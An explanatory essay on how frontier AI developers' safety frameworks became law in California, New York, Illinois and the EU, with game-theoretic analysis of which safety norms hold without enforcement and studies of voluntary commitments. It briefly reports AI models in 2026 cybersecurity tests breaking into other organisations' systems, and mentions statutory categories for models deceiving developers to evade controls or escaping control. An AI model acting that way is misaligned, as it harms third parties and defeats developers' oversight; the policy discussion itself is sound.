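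The cryptographic weaknesses are even harder to fix, because no single maker can do it. Everyone who relies on the affected methods has to replace them. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the replacement in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, but other organisations will presumably take longer. The companies set no date for publishing their findings, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is also a reason not to rely on secrecy for long.

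### Whose rule is it?

Many apparent release norms are one company's decision about one model. OpenAI wrote the GPT-2 timetable, Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners, and OpenAI decided which of Astra's abilities to hold back. Each decision was an instruction to particular staff about a particular product, so it was a rule of organisation, or simply a command. Renting out strong models through servers and posting weights with a standard licence are different because, although individual companies did these things first, no one wrote them as rules for the industry.

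Most of the practices the government has written down already existed. Before the June order, CAISI was testing models and companies were choosing early users. The order also changed these practices by adding the classified threshold and giving officials a part in choosing the early users.

The written framework is general in form, since any developer may use it, but its effects depend on decisions about specific models and partners. Coordinated disclosure is closer to a general rule because a 90-day deadline applies to any maker whose product has a flaw, and the people who set the deadline did not know which makers those would be.

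Officials who approve a list of partners know exactly who will get a model first, which makes early access largely a made order. They can foresee much less about what follows, including how soon a developer in Hangzhou or Paris will publish the weights of a model that can do the same things. Similarly, in 2019 OpenAI could set the release date of each version of GPT-2, but it could not control whether others would replicate the model, as two people at Brown did that August.

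## How did company safety frameworks become law?

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on dangerous capabilities, which the developer is supposed to consult when deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Since January 2026, California has required every large frontier developer to have a framework and comply with it.

Most frameworks have the same three parts. Capability thresholds describe the abilities that would lead the company to treat a model as dangerous, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Each threshold triggers safeguards, usually measures that make a released model harder to misuse and security that makes its weights harder to steal. The framework also names the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It makes sense to settle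 all this beforehand because a company with a finished model and customers waiting will be tempted to judge the danger leniently.

### From one company's policy to the Seoul commitments

In September 2023 Anthropic published its framework, which it called a Responsible Scaling Policy and modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level had its own required precautions. Anthropic placed its models at the time at level 2, and reserved level 3 for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. It promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards, but weakened that promise in February 2026. The team that became METR had worked on the idea with Anthropic, and published a general description of it the same month as Anthropic's policy.

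OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023, with a similar structure but different terms. It graded models from low to critical in four areas of risk. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing one only if it scored high or lower. An internal advisory group made recommendations, the company's leaders decided, and the board could overrule them. Google DeepMind published its version in May 2024. It defined "critical capability levels" and committed the company to regular tests that would give early warning when a model was approaching one, but it included little about who would make decisions.

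Governments were encouraging companies to publish safety frameworks. Britain asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and the number later rose to twenty. They promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit of February 2025 and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in the spring of 2025.

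*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, proposals and voluntary codes by the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that the Seoul text came out of several weeks of negotiation with the companies. So the commitments were a deliberate agreement about an existing practice. Anthropic's policy had been a rule of organisation, written for its own staff. Under the Seoul text, every company that signed accepted much the same requirement but chose its own thresholds.

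California's legislature first tried to go much further with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and commissioned an expert study, published in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then added transparency requirements to a narrower bill, SB 53. The state Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May, and it approved the final text by 29 to 8 in September, according to the legislative record in Plural's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary from that summer noted that the new state bills left out SB 1047's liability provisions.

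Legislators copied a good deal from the companies: the published document, tiers of dangerous capability, safeguards that depend on test results, and a review before release. CSIS found that the stricter state bills failed and that those that became law mirrored existing industry practice. But some of the law came from elsewhere. The 10²⁶ operations figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order and remained in use after the order ended. Whistleblower protection was another of the study's recommendations.

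Twenty companies promised in Seoul to hold back any model whose risks they could not control, but California's legislators did not include this duty in the state's statute.

### What California's law requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must all publish a transparency report with each new model, report serious incidents, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million, must have a safety framework.

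The legislature defined catastrophic risk narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
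- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere, and it doesn't count a fall in a company's share price as damage. It also excludes harm that accumulates across separate incidents. If a model helped with ten thousand frauds, the total damage might exceed $1 billion without any single fraud coming close to that amount.

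A framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics. The first five are outside standards and best practices, capability thresholds, safeguards, the review before a model is released or used extensively inside the company, and assessment by third parties. The other five are updates to the framework, the security of unreleased weights, incidents, internal governance, and the risks of the company's own use of its models. The legislature chose the topics but let each company decide how to approach them. For example, a developer could set its threshold for biological weapons wherever it liked, as long as it described how it did so.

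Under the section on penalties, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. The state can therefore enforce rules that a company wrote for its own staff. The penalty is small, though, since even for the smallest company in this group, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

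Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The only category that doesn't require actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

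Under that wording, California probably could not have required OpenAI or Anthropic to report the test accidents of July 2026. Their models broke into other organisations' systems, but nobody was injured and the damage was far less than $1 billion. Those accidents changed testing practice more than anything else that year, and the public learned of them because the companies chose to disclose them.

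### The law points to the industry, and the industry is the regulated firms

Under the first of the ten topics, a developer must describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. It does not have to adopt any of them, but once its framework promises to follow a particular standard, ignoring that standard becomes a violation.

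National and international standards are fairly easy to identify. The US standards agency, NIST, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a series of AI standards. "Industry-consensus best practices" are much harder to identify. The statute doesn't define the phrase, so it is unclear which companies make up the industry, how many have to agree, and where to find what they agreed on. The most obvious source is the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes reports on how to write and apply frameworks. Its members include several of the companies the law regulates.

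The law is partly circular. The legislature found that developers had established safety frameworks "as an industry best practice" and required large developers to have one. Each framework must describe how the developer takes account of the industry's best practices, and the best evidence of those practices is what other large developers have put in their frameworks.

An advantage of this arrangement is that the law can keep up with new practices without amendment. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic began asking its testing partners to check that a test environment had no internet connection. If other developers adopt the same check, it will become the kind of industry practice that every large developer's framework has to address. If the California legislature had written a list of tests in 2025, the list would not have included this check.

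The same mechanism would work in reverse. If the leading developers all relaxed a threshold, the consensus would relax too, and with it the standard the law refers to, without any company breaking a rule. Hayek's merchants also made the customs that bound them, but a merchant was a buyer one day and a seller the next, so he had some reason to want rules that were fair to both. The developers' consensus on how to prevent an attack with a biological weapon does not include the people who would die in one.

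Outsiders have some influence, since government bodies write national standards and groups such as METR publish their own views of good practice. But the number of people involved is small. CSIS attributes the similarity of American and European rules to "coevolution", in which the same companies, academics and campaign groups took part in drafting after drafting. Anthropic published a model transparency law for legislators to use in July 2025, while the state bills were under discussion. The legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the study that SB 53 cites, later co-wrote a report on how to implement the law, and now works at Anthropic. Another contributor to the implementation report has moved to the California office that receives the incident reports.

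None of this suggests bad faith. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reasonably argues that codifying what major companies already claim to do makes competition fairer, because a competitor can no longer save money by doing less. In Hayek's terms, the legislature articulated an existing practice. It also openly credited the people who had made that practice, whereas readers of Justinian's code could not have learned from the text who had made its rules. It remains an open question whether the practice was good enough to become law.

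### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The original version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, as the Carnegie Endowment commentary noted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, only after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced much of the text with California's. They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

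The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same ten topics as California's law, almost word for word, and repeats the finding that frameworks were already an industry best practice. But a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California's law requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. New York is also creating an office inside its Department of Financial Services that can write regulations and ask developers to publish more. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, developers will report to this office instead of to the Attorney General.

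By mid-2026, safety statutes were spreading from state to state much as frameworks had spread from company to company. Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law when Governor JB Pritzker signed its bill on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law uses "the same core regulatory template". According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the main addition is that each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance.

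In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect their systems, but it doesn't say in much detail how. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice supplies the details. A signatory must write a framework, analyse four named risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), look for others, and send the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the European market. Unlike any of the three American statutes, the chapter also requires developers to set their own limit on acceptable risk in advance, and not to go ahead while the risk is above it.

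Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027, frameworks and audits in January 2028 | Duties under the Act since August 2025, penalties since August 2026 |
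| Who must have a framework | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Over 10²⁵ operations, or any model the AI Office designates |
| Outside checks | Developer describes its use of them | Same | Annual audit of compliance | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by severity |
| Who sees the framework | The public, with redactions | Same | Same | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
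| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Where thresholds come from | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, for risks the Code names |

The last row matters most because it shows that four legislatures and committees, with quite different attitudes to regulation, all decided how a company must report on its thresholds but let the company set them. That may be sensible when so few people outside the companies know how to set a threshold. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states, argues that legislators should begin by requiring transparency because detailed rules could not keep up with the technology.

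The EU Code's requirement for outside evaluation was contested, as its exceptions show. A developer does not need an outside evaluator if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Companies complained that the requirement went beyond the Act, according to CSIS, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the drafting groups, insisted that companies should not be left to judge their own safety. Legislators removed similar requirements from earlier drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

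Illinois kept its audit. Under the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks. That includes whether the company does what its framework promises, but not whether the promises are adequate, so a developer with a modest framework could pass more easily than one with an ambitious framework.

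The audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", so Illinois is relying on a second body of practice, which hardly exists yet. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* objects that audits without a clear and trusted evaluation framework will be inconsistent or even meaningless. The worry is fair, although the group campaigns for a single national rule and would presumably dislike any state audit. Most likely, the first auditors will work out a method and others will copy it. They may start early, since the companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 are due to hire outside auditors by the end of December, a year before the Illinois duty begins.

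As of early December 2026, California has the only American frontier-safety statute whose framework duties are in force. Congress has not passed a frontier-safety statute. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would preempt the state laws for three years. In late November, Rubenstein (2026) was still urging the states, in *The Myth of Inevitability*, to act unless Congress did. The states have partly prepared for a federal rule. California and New York can accept reports made under an equivalent federal system. Illinois will accept a federal substitute for its law only if the substitute also requires independent audits.

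### Can a company rewrite its own duties?

Critics of SB 53 saw a clear weakness in holding developers to commitments that the developers can change. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that a developer could publish a framework saying, in effect, that it does almost nothing about the risks the law covers because it thinks them unimportant. A developer that has made a stronger commitment can drop it by publishing an updated policy. The group also expected that, without outside verification, the state would catch only egregious violations.

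Under the statute, a large developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It doesn't need anyone's permission, and the justification doesn't have to convince anyone. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation presented New York's RAISE Act as a better model because the bill required companies to have reasonable safety protocols. Within a few months, the bill had been rewritten without that requirement.

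Making promises enforceable may also lead companies to promise less. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet SB 53 and similar laws. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be. A company that wants to keep experimenting has a legitimate reason to separate the two. But the state can fine Anthropic for departing from the compliance framework and apparently not for departing from the voluntary policy. If other companies do the same, the frameworks they publish to comply with the law could come to include only what they are sure they can deliver.

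The fullest reply comes from the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early risk entrenching rules that do not work, but waiting may expose society to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later policies. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, had described the statute similarly a few weeks after Newsom signed it, as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures".

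On this view, letting companies rewrite their frameworks is tolerable because each revision leaves a record. Anyone can compare the old version with the new one and read the company's reasons. A legislature that later wanted to set a minimum would know what several companies had tried and given up, which is much more than California's legislators knew when they passed SB 1047 in 2024.

The argument depends on someone being able to check the evidence and act on it, but California's law relies more on trusting companies than on checking their claims. The companies write the summaries that the state receives, and the Act gives the state no power to inspect a model. Assessments of risk from internal use are exempt from public records requests. The office's yearly reports on incidents, which start in January 2027, will be anonymous and aggregated. Ziosi and colleagues themselves call the law a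 first step, and want California to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

New York can act on the evidence more easily than California can. California's Department of Technology must make recommendations every year, but only about whom the law covers, and changing the duties requires a new statute. New York's office can write regulations as it learns, and from 2028 it must also recommend changes to the law. If the reason for requiring disclosure is to inform later rules, New York's law is better designed, even though it borrowed most of its text from California's.

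### Formal standards

Practice can also become a duty through a standards committee. ISO has a joint committee on AI with the IEC, which sets electrical standards. After a standard is proposed, experts from national bodies draft it, and those bodies then comment and vote on the draft. The process typically takes about three years.

The committee's best-known result is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets out how an organisation should manage AI. The organisation must have a policy, assess its risks, assign responsibility and keep improving, and an independent firm can certify that it meets these requirements. Anthropic obtained certification in January 2025. Because the standard has to suit a hospital or a bank as well as a frontier developer, it contains no capability thresholds. Certification can show that a company makes decisions in an orderly way, but a company could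 follow the standard faithfully and still accept a great deal of risk.

In Europe, standards have more legal force. A harmonised standard is one that the European committees have written at the Commission's request and the Commission has accepted. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked the committees, CEN and CENELEC, for a set of AI standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted special measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. A month later the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because companies still had no standards to follow.

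Those standards mostly cover high-risk uses such as recruitment, not frontier models. The Code of Practice serves as a substitute until a harmonised standard for frontier models exists. Thirteen experts finished the Code in under a year, which may help explain why it came first.

Delay in setting standards is a serious problem in a field where companies rewrite their frameworks every year, but some of it comes from features that people value. National bodies get a vote, drafts go out for comment, and a company cannot revise the result by itself. Standards committees are organisations in Hayek's sense, with members, agendas and deadlines, but they usually write down a version of what practitioners already do. Many of the practitioners on these committees work for large companies. If ISO publishes a standard on catastrophic risk from AI, developers in California will have to describe how they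 approach that standard as soon as it appears.

### A lost cargo of coal

The oldest way for a practice to become law is through the courts, and the usual starting point in American law is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast from Virginia when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs had taken shelter after hearing storm warnings broadcast by a naval radio station, but the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had no working radio receivers.

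Cheap and reliable receivers were on sale by then, but few tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court, held that the tugs were unseaworthy without them. Hand accepted that a trade's custom is good evidence of reasonable care, because prudent practice is usually common practice. But he held that the courts must finally decide what care requires, since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

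The same reasoning could apply if someone sues a developer for negligence. The state laws leave room for such cases. California's duties add to any others a company has, and New York's statute creates no private right to sue but preserves existing ones. A claimant could use rival companies' frameworks and system cards to show that a precaution was common and affordable. American courts also generally admit a company's own policies as evidence of what care was reasonable, but do not treat them as the legal standard.

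A developer would want to argue that it did what everyone else did, but the case of the tugs weakens that argument. Suppose that an AI model in a cybersecurity test breaks into a stranger's network because nobody checked whether the test environment was connected to the internet. Few testers may have made that check before the summer of 2026. But the check is inexpensive, like a radio receiver, so a court could find that the whole industry had been careless.

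This offers a partial way out of California's circle, because a judge deciding what was reasonable can find the industry's consensus inadequate. It is slow, though, because somebody has to suffer harm first, show that the missing precaution would have prevented it, and refuse to settle. Hand's decision came more than four years after the storm, whereas California began requiring companies to publish safety frameworks less than two and a half years after Anthropic published its first.

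The case only partly fits Hayek's picture of a judge. Hand found that tug owners had no settled custom about radios, since only one line supplied them, so his ruling filled a gap in existing practice, as Hayek thought judges should. But his more famous remark, that even a universal custom might fall short, was not needed to decide the case. It allows a judge to tell an entire trade that its expectations were wrong, which is closer to the correcting role Hayek gave to legislatures.

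## Which safety norms hold without enforcement?

For most of their short history, no court or regulator has enforced AI safety norms. Some have held anyway, while others were abandoned once they became burdensome. Hayek's account of why people follow rules helps explain the difference.

Hayek thought people follow some rules because they face similar circumstances and others because they share a culture. He thought someone may have to enforce a third kind, because each person would gain by ignoring those rules.

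Frontier developers have rules of all three kinds. They all publish their models' best scores because customers compare models. Many of their researchers came from universities, where it is customary to describe a new system in a paper, which probably helps explain why companies published long documents about their models before any law required it. Thorough testing for dangerous capabilities mostly belongs to the third kind, because it uses staff time and computing power and can delay a launch, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

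Hayek could imagine a society that kept its rules without a government, but he thought a government was needed in most circumstances to make people obey them. In his view, enforcing general rules did not turn a cosmos into a taxis. A safety norm that needs a regulator can therefore still be part of a spontaneous order.

The three kinds are hard to tell apart in practice. A custom may last because people learned it from their teachers, or because anyone who broke it alone would be worse off. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the difference more precise.

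### Matching a reporting format

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost everyone chose noon. They had no reason to prefer that place except that the other person would probably think of it too.

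The philosopher David Lewis used problems like this to define a convention in *Convention* (1969). People follow a convention because they expect others to follow it, and they prefer to follow it as long as the others do. They also know this about one another. A different rule would also have worked, just as driving on the left works as well as driving on the right.

The economist Robert Sugden argued in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986) that conventions can develop among people who never explicitly agreed to them. In a later essay he described a Yorkshire fishing village where the first person on the shore after a storm could gather driftwood into a pile and put two stones on top. Other villagers left the pile alone, although no official protected it.

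A shared format for reporting test results could last without enforcement. Suppose five developers each choose between two formats, and each gains 1 for every rival using the same format, because customers can then compare their models more easily. If everyone uses the first format, each developer gets 4. A developer that switches alone gets 0, so none has an incentive to switch.

A shared format may last even if it is the worse of two. Suppose that matching a rival is worth 1 on the current format and 1.5 on the other. All five developers would get 6 if they switched together, but if they switched one at a time, the first would get 0 instead of 4, and the second would get 1.5 instead of 3. The third would be the first to gain by switching, since it would get 3 instead of 2.

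A standards body or a legislature can solve this problem by announcing a format and a date. If developers believe the announcement, each has a reason to switch without the threat of a fine. Agreeing on the format may be harder, because each developer will prefer one close to what it already uses.

### Paying for a test that protects everyone

Now suppose the same five developers decide whether to test their models thoroughly. Testing costs a developer 4. Each of the five, including the one that tests, gains 1.5, perhaps because testing reduces the chance of a disaster that would discredit the whole industry. The numbers in both games are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

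| Number of other developers that test | Result for a developer that tests | Result for a developer that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 6 |

Whatever the others do, a developer gains 2.5 by skipping the test, because it saves 4 and loses only the 1.5 it would have received from its own test. If all five skip the test, each gets 0, whereas each would get 3.5 if they all tested. A developer that skips the test while the other four run it gets 6, the highest payoff. This is a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players.

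If a regulator notices every skipped test, a penalty above 2.5 makes testing the better choice for each developer, and at exactly 2.5 the two choices are equally good. If the regulator notices only one skipped test in four, the threshold rises to 10.

By this standard, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation looks low, since launching a few days early could be worth more than that. The bad publicity from a lawsuit may well deter companies more than the fine.

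Developers release new models repeatedly, so they can punish one another for skipping tests without a regulator. Suppose they all test until one of them defects, after which nobody tests again. The defector gets 6 once and 0 in every later round, while a developer that keeps testing gets 3.5 each round. If it values each round at *d* times the one before, testing forever is worth 3.5/(1 − *d*). That is at least 6 when *d* is 5/12 or more, so developers keep testing if they value the next round at about 42% or more of the present one.

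The other developers also have to notice when one skips its tests. If a developer can skip two rounds before they notice, it gets 6 twice, and *d* has to be at least about 0.65 to deter it. A company that thinks the next model could decide the whole race will give later rounds little weight, however patient its managers are.

This threat is flawed because it punishes a breach of the norm by abandoning the norm. After one defection, the other four could still get 2 each by continuing to test, so they would lose by carrying out the threat. The public, whose losses are not in the table, would also lose a protection. The four would be tempted to forgive the defector, and a developer that expects forgiveness has less reason to keep testing.

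The developers could instead stop testing for one round and then start again. This does less damage but is a weaker threat, and it works only if *d* is at least 5/7, or about 0.71. A punishment that falls on the defector alone, such as a fine or the loss of customers, would be better, since the others could keep testing.

### Which game is each norm?

Real norms rarely match either game exactly, but most of them are closer to one than to the other.

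| Norm | A developer's own reason to follow it | What to expect without enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing capability scores | Good scores attract customers | Almost every developer does it |
| Sharing formats, licences and labels for AI-made content | They are more useful when others use them too | They last, even if better ones exist |
| Protecting model weights | Rivals would like to have them | Good protection against rivals, perhaps less against foreign intelligence services |
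| Publishing a system card at launch | Readers expect one, though candour can be costly | Cards appear, with gaps and delays |
| Testing thoroughly | It may reveal faults that would embarrass the company | Developers test while it is cheap and quick |
| Pausing until safeguards are ready | Very little, if rivals carry on | Developers give it up under pressure |

Developers would publish good capability scores whatever their rivals did, so this practice needs neither a convention nor a penalty and fits Hayek's first kind of rule. System cards are harder to place because developers want to match what readers expect of a card, but each would rather leave out its own unflattering results.

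Testing stops being a dilemma if developers gain enough from their own testing. In the example, the developer's own benefit would have to rise from 1.5 to 4. After the accidents of July 2026, developers had a direct interest in sealing their test environments, because another break-in could expose them to lawsuits and lose them customers. Rules about test environments are therefore likely to hold better than rules about how long to test.

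### What happened to the promises of 2023 and 2024?

The White House commitments of 2023 are a reasonable test because the companies made them in public but faced no penalty for breaking them. Seven companies signed that July, eight more in September, and Apple a year later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole group resolved the disagreements.

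The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The results for particular promises fit the two games fairly well:

- All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues put down to market forces.
- The eight companies that make audio or images averaged 84% on marking AI-made content. Six of the eight sit on the steering committee of the coalition that runs a shared labelling standard.
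- Companies averaged 34% on offering rewards to outsiders who report flaws.
- Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every type of risk in the commitments, and only those two had agreements to share non-public information with the government.

The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average score, 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the individual company scores fit 17%. These low scores may not contradict the table above, where companies have their own reason to guard their weights, because a company that guards them well also has a reason not to explain how, and some signatories hardly develop models at all.

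The same difficulty affects the whole study, because only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information. A zero may therefore mean that a company broke a promise or that it kept the promise quietly. A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed what the company did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. If so, the White House had partly written down what those companies were already doing.

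The Seoul commitments of 2024 went beyond publishing a safety framework, but some signatories did not do even that. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had not published one, including all three Chinese companies. This is a rather poor result, since publishing a document takes little effort and anyone can check whether a company has done it.

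In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined what the other twelve had committed to. The team, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 criteria it derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

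A company that combined the best provision on each point from the twelve frameworks would have scored 54%, three times the median. The companies had therefore copied the idea of a framework much more readily than its demanding parts, as one would expect if having a framework is a convention but committing to demanding safeguards is a dilemma. Inexperience may explain some of the gap, since companies have had only a few years to learn to manage these risks.

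The frameworks also give companies a lot of discretion. Under many of them, a company "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, and all twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would accept. Several measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lower standards across the industry, because each company can point to the last one that relaxed its own.

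xAI shows how a company can keep a threshold from ever binding it. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose scores on cybersecurity tests exceeded those thresholds, and the final framework, published that August, no longer included them. A company that writes its own rule can change the rule instead of its conduct.

Stelling and colleagues scored texts rather than behaviour, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly. They also had to judge how fully a passage met each criterion. SaferAI had helped one of the twelve companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. The criteria describe an ideal that Stelling and colleagues did not expect any company to meet yet.

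More recent ratings cover a wider range of conduct. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh, while Meta had risen from sixth to fourth. Mistral came last, although it is based in the European Union and had signed the EU's entire Code of Practice. The ratings appeared a month before the EU could begin to impose penalties.

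Axios reported the ratings in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-source developers, because businesses that download its models can add whatever safety controls they need. This is fair for safeguards on a finished product, but it does not explain a low grade for anything Mistral could have done before publishing the weights.

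The index also describes a norm that companies abandoned. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, but all four gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. A dilemma could produce this result, since a company that refuses military work loses contracts to its rivals. The companies may also have changed their minds for other reasons, and the sequence of events alone isn't enough to tell which mattered more.

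### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind was a harder test than any of these, because a company that paused for long could lose its place at the frontier. The original 2023 policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had made the risk acceptable.

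The promise had an escape clause in a footnote, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI. At first the clause applied only in an extreme emergency. From the second version on, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct them.

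On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributed the change to "a collective action problem", the general name for situations like the testing game. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

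Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post announcing the new version. Its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic added that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the safeguards it would eventually need might be impossible for one company to achieve.

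The ambiguity also matters for the repeated game, because developers can only punish a defection they can recognise. If a company cannot tell whether its own model has crossed a threshold, its rivals are unlikely to know either. Williams and Freund describe a related problem with Anthropic's old policy. Crossing a threshold could trigger a costly pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that it had crossed one.

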